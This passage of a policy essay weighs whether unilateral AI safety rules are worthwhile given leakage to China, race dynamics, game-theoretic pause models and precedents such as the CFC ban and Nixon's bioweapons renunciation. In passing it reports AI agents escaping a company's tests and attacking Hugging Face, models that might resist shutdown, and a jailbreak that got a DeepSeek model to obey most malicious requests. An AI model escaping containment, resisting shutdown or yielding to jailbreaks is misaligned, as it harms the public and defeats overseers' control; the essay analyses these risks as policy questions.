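Chips are the main limit on how fast Chinese developers could expand if an American rule slowed their competitors. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Slowing OpenAI would not give the Chinese developer DeepSeek more chips. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they also have less money to expand.

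The shortage matters less for serving customers, because most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the model. An American company can switch to a Chinese model without using Chinese computers. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would reduce leakage from American rules.

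Open weights make leakage hard to avoid when the harm comes from misuse. Suppose a new safeguard stops 100 criminals from using an American model. If half of them switch to a Chinese model that lets them do 40 percent as much damage, L is 0.2. As Chinese models improve, the criminals lose less by switching and L rises. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese AI to match the worrying capabilities of today's best American AI about six months later. An American safeguard against misuse therefore mainly gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing the software that criminals would attack.

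Training can also move abroad without any Chinese company being involved. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on data centers would encourage companies to train and run their models in another state or country, and suggest taxing consumption because customers move less easily. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes tradable permits for the computing that companies use to run models, calls this relocation "AI leakage" and recommends giving out free permits to prevent it. Both arguments are based on experience with other taxes and with carbon regulation, not on measurements of how AI companies behave. The problem is smaller for a rule that applies wherever a company trains its models. If Congress imposed such a rule requiring OpenAI to test its models, OpenAI could not avoid the tests by moving a training run to Norway.

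### Whether slowing American firms slows Chinese ones

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. By following, they can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training material, and pick up ideas from published research or spies.

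Foreign competitors can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. A developer sends an American model a great many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. This is cheap compared with discovering the skills. American companies spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

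That experiment shows how powerful the technique is, but DeepSeek was copying its own work. The evidence that Chinese companies copy American models on a large scale comes mainly from the American side. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag would almost double without distillation, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for all forms of following. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) points out that the White House, in a memo complaining of "industrial-scale campaigns", also conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full performance. The researcher Zilan Qian, quoted by Thorbecke, thinks the share of China's grey-market accounts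 used for systematic distillation is probably overstated.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water-skier behind it, who has to slow down when the boat does. In Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an international relations scholar uses this comparison to argue that American rules would also delay the Chinese government's access to advanced AI. If so, L could be negative.

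If American companies stopped improving their models today, Chinese companies could keep learning from the existing ones and might match them in about half a year. After that, they would have nobody to follow. The estimates show how far behind Chinese companies would be without American help, but not how fast they could advance from the frontier on their own.

Chinese AI companies are highly capable. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by one count of papers at the field's main conference, though many of them work abroad. DeepSeek has invented methods that make models more efficient. American researchers also learn from Chinese work. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student opinion piece in the Stanford Review, describes a Stanford course that allowed only models from the Chinese company Alibaba for final projects. But Chinese companies have usually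 pursued goals that American companies set. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive decided to work on language models after seeing ChatGPT, and might otherwise have chosen self-driving cars.

Some Chinese companies are trying to become less dependent on American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited by AI Under Heaven, he believed that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make Claude hard to overtake. If more Chinese companies did the same, an American slowdown would slow them less.

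American companies are also trying to end Chinese developers' dependence on distilling their models. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though the effect may not last and the measures may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. If the measures work, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but a later slowdown in the United States will slow them less. Blocking distillation therefore partly conflicts with relying on that dependence to hold China back.

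If a rule delays American development by a few months, L could therefore be close to zero or negative for risks from new capabilities. L is probably positive for misuse, because criminals can switch to existing models. If a rule halts development for several years, the evidence about distillation gives little reason to expect a low L.

### Britain's small share of the frontier

The United Kingdom would find it much harder to reduce global risk alone. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American owner could move the work to California. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that Britain lacks the American government's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. When they wrote, the British government had promised but not passed a law on the most advanced AI.

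Suppose development in Britain accounts for 2 percent of a 1 percent global risk of extinction. A British rule that eliminated its share would lower the global risk from 1 percent to 0.98 percent. If Google responded by moving the work abroad, and nine-tenths of the British risk moved with it, the global risk would fall only to 0.998 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is still worth $200 to each British resident, or about $14 billion in total. A cheap testing rule might therefore pass a cost-benefit test even though it would barely change the danger.

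Britain has had more influence by persuading other countries. In 2023, it set up the AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and held the first international summit on AI safety, where both the United States and China signed a non-binding declaration. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. If larger countries copied such a regulator, L would be negative, and the effect abroad could be many times the effect at home.

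### What China already requires

Chinese AI companies are subject to more national AI rules than American ones. The main ones that took effect from 2022 to early 2026 are:

| In force from | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Companies register algorithms that can influence public opinion, and let users switch off personal recommendations |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", including deepfakes | Companies label altered media and verify users' identities |
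| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Companies assess the security of services that can influence public opinion, register their algorithms, and prevent illegal content |
| September 2025 | Labels for AI content | Companies add visible labels and hidden markers to AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The state commits itself to monitoring AI risks, and fines for serious security failures rise |

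China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the closest it has to a safety law for models. Taipei Times (2024) reports that developers must tell the government how they train their algorithms and pass stringent safety tests, which partly check that the output agrees with socialist values. Regulators dropped some of the most demanding requirements after companies objected. For example, the draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version calls for effective measures to improve the data.

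China's rules largely leave out catastrophic risk. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in China, and exempt research and internal use. They would not cover a swarm of agents that escaped during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A 2024 technical standard for the security assessments lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, but not loss of control or help with making biological weapons. A government-backed framework from 2025 discusses both dangers, but it is only advisory.

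The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the rules mainly by deciding which services may open to the public. It had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse, it reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products. Despite this enforcement, a company that registers its chatbot, filters political content and labels its images can comply without testing whether the model would resist being switched off.

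China therefore regulates its AI companies but leaves them largely unconstrained in the respect that matters most for premise 3. The rules still affect competition, as when Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months. The government may also expect the rules to help the industry. Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) describes them as a form of industrial policy, meant to make people trust AI enough to use it. Chinese officials have since called for stronger oversight at home and abroad, including at the UN Security Council in September 2026, but these calls do not oblige Chinese companies to test anything.

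### When other countries follow

The ban on spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is an example of one country acting first on a global risk and others eventually following. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage.

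Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, whose chemical companies competed with American ones, agreed only to cut the use of CFCs in spray cans by 30 percent and to limit production capacity. World production fell for a few years, then returned to roughly its earlier peak by the mid-1980s as refrigerators, foams and solvents used more CFCs. This growth shows that a successful rule on one use can leave most of the long-term problem in place. Most of the growth was not leakage, because the ban did not cause it.

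Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, nine years after the American ban, and promised to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They later strengthened this to a complete phase-out. By 1987 British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986, partly because it expected more American rules and did not want to face them alone. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 it offered poorer countries money to comply, and China joined in 1991.

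The United States would have gained from applying the Montreal Protocol's limits even if no other country had. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports government estimates that acting alone would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of almost $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If other countries took part, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion at the same cost.

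AI lacks several of the conditions that made this agreement possible. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning, but it did not convince governments the way the ozone hole did. Countries expect to gain military power from AI, which they did not expect from spray cans. Nine years is also far longer than a lead of six or seven months. The nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a training method that made AI systems safer at almost no cost. Chinese companies would have good reason to copy it, as they already copy methods that make models more capable.

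## Losing a strategic lead to a rival state

Unlike CFCs, AI could bring military power, so a government that restricts its AI companies risks losing more than business. If AI comes to decide wars, or lets a government control a whole population, a country that regulates to avoid one catastrophe could bring about another by letting a rival take the lead. Critics who hold this view may still think AI is dangerous, and many of them want to win the race because they think AI will be so powerful.

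In the inequality (1 − L) × H > C, this danger belongs to C, the competitive cost. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of losing control of AI by 1 percentage point but raises by 5 points the chance that an authoritarian rival dominates the world. Leaving leakage aside, the rule is worth having only if loss of control would be more than five times as bad as domination. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the rule if they disagree about how much worse one disaster would be than the other.

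### The danger of a Chinese lead

Anthropic, which takes loss of control seriously, makes the case in detail in *2028* (2026). Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how much they could do. AI could remove that limit. Anthropic expects armed forces at war to put new AI capabilities into use within weeks. It also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would become a lead in other military technologies.

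Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and combines them into attacks. The company released it to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also thinks a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would have more reason to skip tests and governments more reason to put off regulation. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. That result is good evidence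 about misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country's companies would keep control of a far more capable system.

Anthropic concludes from this that the United States should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by restricting China's access to chips and to American models. It does not conclude that the United States should drop safety rules. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the restrictions on China, which would handicap its competitors.

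Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His research found that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity affected armies mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than through new weapons. He also finds that China is slow to adopt technology, and that its businesses are about half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. He notes that Amodei wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic now says 2028. If Ding is right, a few months' lead in models adds little to national power, and C is small.

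The history is a good guide to technologies that people have to install and reorganize their work around, but it may be a poor guide to software that attacks other software. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers, using Mythos, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Ding acknowledges that AI might spread faster than electricity did if it starts to improve itself, though he expects even that to take time.

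Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances. To justify a large C, critics of regulation need to explain how having a better model would lead to dominating other countries, and this is the least developed part of their case.

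In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three strategic dangers of racing: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the winning system. War becomes more likely because states cannot count AI capabilities as they can count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A government might also strike first in a crisis if it feared its rival was about to find its hidden submarines or block its missiles. The authors note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures, but fear alone could prompt a strike. A large American lead would therefore reduce some dangers and increase others.

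### What the case for deregulation needs

Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the claim that a country should drop safety rules to win:

1. A burst of extra speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow companies enough to matter.
3. Being first brings more security than careless development takes away.

He argues that all three have to be true. Whether the second is true depends on the rule, since a long delay sets firms back far more than testing and reporting do.

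His evidence on the first assumption is that American leads disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

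Test scores exaggerate this convergence. No model can score above 100 percent, so once both countries' models answer nearly every question, the gap in scores closes even if one model is still much better at harder work. A lead is easier to interpret as the time a rival would need to match the leader's present capabilities. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was "at least several months", and other recent estimates are six or seven months.

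If China takes six months to match every American advance, the United States could stay six months ahead for decades. Abiri's figures show that advances spread quickly, which makes an unbeatable lead less likely, but they don't show that China is about to overtake the United States. A short lead would also matter much more at a decisive moment. Anthropic expects AI to do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI, so that a country with better models and more computing power pulls further ahead. That would support the first assumption, but it would also leave people less time to check each model before it helps build its successor, which makes loss of control more likely. So if self-improving AI is a reason to fear a Chinese lead, it is also a reason for safety rules.

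The American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in models. Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from about 10 to 16. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests because they also use American chips. They stockpiled some before the United States restricted exports, smuggle some in, and rent some in data centers in other countries. American law controls the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

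How well these export controls work is disputed. Abiri points to DeepSeek, which used restricted chips to match a leading OpenAI model. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though its full development cost was probably much higher. Anthropic replies that clever methods multiply computing power rather than replace it, and that executives at China's top AI companies call the chip shortage a chief constraint. The two positions are compatible, since Chinese companies have stayed close with a fraction of the chips and would probably be closer if they had more.

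Mythos is the best recent evidence for the third assumption, that being first brings security. For a while, the people repairing software had a tool that most attackers lacked, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. If Anthropic had released it to everyone on the first day, being first would have given criminals the tool sooner. Being first also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face by an American leader's own agents. A lead can improve security if the leader uses it carefully, and rules can require that care, so the assumption does not seem to justify having no rules.

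### Racing to the precipice

Several economists and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to study how competition affects caution. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's level of caution.

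Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each thinks that losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster. The team behind will give up all caution if that lets it win. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, it can therefore afford a caution of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If coming second were worth half as much as winning, the team behind would be less desperate, and the leader could afford a caution of 0.6. In general, the leader can afford

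caution = lead ÷ hostility,

up to a maximum of 1. Hostility is 1 when losing is as bad as disaster and 0 when a team does not mind who wins.

When the teams are level, the formula gives a caution of zero. This supports Anthropic's view that close races are dangerous, and Amodei's remark to ChinaTalk that nothing would stop either side from continuing if the United States and China were neck and neck. But Ding points out that the paper's results are less simple when each team knows only its own capability. Adding competitors then always increases the danger if capability matters little compared with caution, but can reduce it if capability matters more. The model implies that knowing too much about a rival's progress can be harmful, because a team that knows it is behind knows how much care it has to give up.

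In a 2022 model, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe apply similar reasoning to competing states and also find that rivalry can give those states reasons to take too little care.

Armstrong and his coauthors assume that disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy. This assumption favors racing from the start, because someone who considers defeat as bad as extinction has nothing to lose by risking disaster.

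### When a state does best to pause alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, drops that assumption. It examines when a state would serve its own interests by pausing work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant tasks). Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

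Each of two states either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone loses control of its AI. If the winner paused, there is none. Four other quantities matter:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to come first than second. At 1, the loser gets nothing. At 0, it does as well as the winner.
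- D is how bad loss of control would be. Winning safely is worth 1, and coming second to a complete enemy is worth 0, so loss of control is worth −D.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh the gap, because nobody knows what it takes to build superintelligence.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

A state that pauses while its rival races gives up 0.15 of capability. Take a gap of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. By pausing alone, the leader goes from 0.1 ahead to 0.05 behind, and its chance of winning falls from 73 to 38 percent. After allowing for loss of control, the possible outcomes are:

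| | Leader wins safely | Rival wins safely | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 62.1% | 22.9% | 15.0% |
| Leader pauses alone | 37.8% | 52.9% | 9.3% |
| Both pause | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

By pausing alone, the leader gives up about 24.4 percentage points of its chance of a safe win and removes 5.7 points of catastrophic risk. The trade is worthwhile if D is more than 24.4 ÷ 5.7, or about 4.3. The general formula gives the same answer. The leader should pause even though its rival races if

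D ≥ W × (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

With these numbers, that is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.269 − 1 = 4.3.

With a threshold of 4.3, the leader should race only if it thinks coming second would be at least 19 percent as bad as losing control, both measured against winning safely. Many people would consider Chinese dominance less than a fifth as bad as human extinction, but someone who expects it to lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship might not.

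The state that is behind has more to gain from racing. In the example, it should pause alone only if D is at least 13.4, but if the leader has already paused, it should join once D reaches 2.8. Combining these thresholds gives three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe:

- If D is below 2.8, both states race. The paper calls this Preemption.
- If D is between 2.8 and 4.3, both pausing and both racing are stable, because each state will do what it expects the other to do. This is Trust.
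- If D is above 4.3, both pause. This is Safe Harmony.

In the fourth situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and its rival races anyway. This requires a larger gap. At a gap of 0.2, it happens when D is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

If both governments think losing control is equally bad, and put D above 4.3, China would soon join an American pause. But if China's leaders put D at 2, they would race whatever the United States did. An American government that put D above 4.3 would still do better to pause, even though it would probably come second.

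The leader's threshold for pausing alone is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Threshold for D |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| Gap of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 2.7 |
| Pausing is 95% safe instead of 100% | 7.0 |
| Pausing is 90% safe | 14.9 |

The last two rows change an assumption that Roussel and colleagues keep fixed. A pause makes AI completely safe only if researchers use it to find every serious fault. If they find only some, pausing removes less risk for the same loss of speed. If they find none, pausing alone is never worthwhile.

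The model also treats a pause as a limited setback. A state that stopped for good would almost certainly lose to its rival, which would bring the same 15 percent risk. Stopping would remove none of the danger, so no value of D could justify it. The paper's title refers to a moratorium, but its mathematics supports a one-sided pause only if it is temporary.

Other simplifications probably make pausing look better than it is. In the model, the race ends as soon as one state succeeds, so the loser never goes on to build a dangerous system of its own. The model also has only two states, and each decides only once. The 15 percent is a rough figure that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of researchers.

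They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite opinion polls, the statement that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 safety summit, and new government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries in 2023 and 2024. It shows growing concern but doesn't establish whether any government's D is above 4.3. Evidence about China is mixed. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, while Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to build it.

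### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) observed people's actual choices rather than assuming, as game theory does, that players calculate their interests correctly. Participants played in pairs, and each chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

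Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this risk reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main statistical analysis covered 338 participants.

The predictions Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

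They also found that a player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice was more likely to make one too. In the fullest versions of the analysis, when the players were level, the odds were 80 to 90 percent higher after an opponent's unsafe choice. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Nobody had predicted either pattern, so both need another experiment to confirm them.

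If governments behave like these players, recklessness in one country will encourage it in the other, and restraint might spread the same way. But people playing for small stakes are a weak guide to what Washington or Beijing would do. The experiment also doesn't show how people treat externalities, because a careless player could hurt only themselves.

### Spending a lead on safety

In all these models, a leader that is further ahead can take more care. This is the idea behind Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express reports that he believed even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety research. He also proposed measures to keep China behind, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against theft and copying of models.

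The United States has less than a year or two. Its lead is seven months, so if Chinese progress continued at full speed, a seven-month American delay would use it up. If every month of American delay also held Chinese companies back by half a month, because they learn from American models, the lead would last 14 months. Even then, using all of it would end in a close race, where caution is lowest. Amodei's plan therefore needs either a larger lead, like the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or an agreement with China.

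China may see the two halves of the plan as one policy. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times* as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Ding worries that tighter chip controls will undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants. Even if a larger lead made American companies more careful, the Chinese government might be less willing to agree to anything.

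Light safety rules barely reduce the United States' lead over China. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. He expects safety rules to reduce that advantage to 9.8 times, which would shorten the lead by three to six days if each doubling of the ratio is worth the same amount of time. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about two times, which by the same arithmetic would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. A 90-day wait before using each new model would have an effect between these two.

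Chip smuggling also reduces the American lead. In the projections Alexander uses, the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. The agency responsible for stopping it spends about $50 million a year on chip enforcement. Alexander also notes that David Sacks, who opposed safety rules as Trump's AI adviser, worked to loosen the export controls. A government that treats the lead as a matter of survival should worry about chip smuggling and exports long before safety tests, though Sacks's inconsistency doesn't make the objection wrong.

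Some safety rules may protect the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. When a company secures its computers to contain a dangerous AI, it also makes it harder for Chinese spies to break in.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the military to destroy its stockpile and limited research to defense. Three years later, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no inspection system.

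The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its existing biological weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the program's scale only after scientists began to defect in 1989. One of them, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding a program of their own.

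Critics of unilateral restraint can fairly cite this case. The Soviet Union did not follow the American example, violated a treaty it had signed, and hid its program for most of two decades. A secret AI project could exploit an American pause in the same way.

Yet Nixon's decision still looks sound, because the United States gave up little. It could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and its military doubted that biological weapons would be reliable in battle. Developing them would also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The winner's advantage, W in Roussel and colleagues' model, was small. If W is 0.2 instead of 1 in their example, the threshold for pausing alone falls from 4.3 to about 0.1. The Soviet Union had the world's largest biological weapons program for years and gained no known strategic benefit from it.

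It is harder to say how much the renunciation increased the danger abroad. The Soviet program was decades old by 1969, and if Alibek is right that its scientists thought the Americans were still competing, the Soviets would probably have expanded it whether or not the United States gave up its own. In that case, little of the Soviet program counts as leakage, and continuing the American program would only have added a second source of accidents.

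AI differs from biological weapons mainly in what a country would have to give up, because AI is also a large industry with customers such as hospitals and banks. Nuclear weapons might still deter a rival with better AI, unless that AI could find submarines and stop missiles. If deterrence holds, falling somewhat behind in AI is dangerous but survivable, and W is well below 1. Otherwise, the United States has no substitute for the best AI, and the 1969 decision is a poor precedent for a long halt. It is a better precedent for a safety test, which does not require a country to give up AI.

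## Rules designed to limit the competitive loss

How much a country loses by regulating its own AI companies depends partly on how it writes the rule. A law can bind only domestic companies, or everyone who sells in the country. It can exempt small companies, come with public money for the safety work, or loosen if a rival catches up. In a 2026 report on AI that automates AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that policies should avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries". By this criterion, if two rules prevent the same harm, the better one is the one that disadvantages the careful country less. The criterion is one of five, and it doesn't set how large a disadvantage is worth accepting for a safer model.

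### Binding everyone who sells in a market

A market-access rule binds every firm that sells in a territory, wherever it is based. The main example is the EU AI Act, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. If OpenAI, Alibaba and the French company Mistral sell the same kind of model in Paris, they owe the same duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. The Act also requires risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models.

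Competition outside the EU is less equal. If these duties cost each company €20 million and Mistral competes in Brazil with a Chinese company that stays out of Europe, the Chinese company has €20 million more to spend on its next model. It can also use an untested model in its own offices to speed up research. The Act excludes all military AI, so it neither holds European armies back nor makes anyone's military AI safer.

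The United States has done almost the reverse. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Trump administration has since the summer run an unpublished "voluntary framework" for releasing frontier models that exempts Chinese open-weight models. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models too, but American technology companies objected. A rule that holds back only American models fails the Institute for Progress's criterion. Congress could instead require the same tests for any model a company offers in the United States, though this would not stop people from downloading models from foreign servers.

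### The Brussels effect

A large market's rules can also change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, companies follow the EU's rules worldwide when five conditions hold: the EU market is too valuable to leave; the EU has the expertise and power to enforce its rules; those rules are stricter than other countries'; they apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to European consumers; and making a separate version for Europe costs more than using one version everywhere.

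The last condition separates AI rules that might spread from those that probably won't. Suppose a developer earns €500 million a year in Europe, and testing a model during training costs €100 million. Training a second, untested model for other countries would cost another €300 million, so the developer tests one model and sells it everywhere. Now suppose the EU instead makes the developer switch off a profitable feature. The developer would lose €80 million in profit by switching it off only in Europe and €400 million by switching it off worldwide. A setting that recognizes European users costs very little, so the developer keeps the feature everywhere else.

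Companies can also withhold a product. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its new image-and-text models in the EU, and Apple delayed several AI features there. Both blamed European regulation.

Foreign governments may also resist. In 2012, the EU began charging airlines for the carbon they emitted on flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to take part without permission, and Congress authorized the US government to bar American airlines from complying. That November, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights to and from other continents, and the EU has never fully restored it. An EU rule that stopped the release of a leading American model could meet similar resistance. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

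### Charging for imports

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is designed to equalize carbon costs between European and foreign factories. Suppose making a ton of imported steel released 2 tons of carbon dioxide. If a European permit costs €80 per ton of carbon dioxide and the foreign producer has already paid €10 per ton at home, the importer owes 2 × (80 − 10) = €140. The charge has applied to iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity since January 2026, but importers will not start paying until 2027. It will rise until 2034 as European factories lose their free permits.

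In the studies that Branger and Quirion pooled, border charges reduced average leakage from 14 to 6 percent. But the charges do not help a German steelmaker that sells in Turkey, because it still pays for European permits and its Turkish competitors do not.

A similar charge for AI would be hard to calculate because AI has no equivalent of a ton of carbon dioxide. Two experts could easily disagree a thousandfold about the expected harm from one model. A government could instead base the charge on what its own developers spend on safety. If tests add 1 percent to an American company's costs, customers would pay a 1 percent tax on untested foreign models. This would put sellers on more equal terms, but the untested models would still be on sale and just as dangerous.

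A border charge also needs an importer and a price. Someone who downloads a free Chinese model pays nothing, so a charge of 1 percent of the price would raise nothing. The government could tax cloud companies that sell access to the model, but customers who run it on their own computers would avoid the tax. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, it makes more sense to ban sales until the model passes a test.

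### Exempting smaller developers

American frontier AI laws and bills limit their economic cost mainly through size thresholds. Several apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and place the heaviest duties on companies that earn over $500 million a year.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
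| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |
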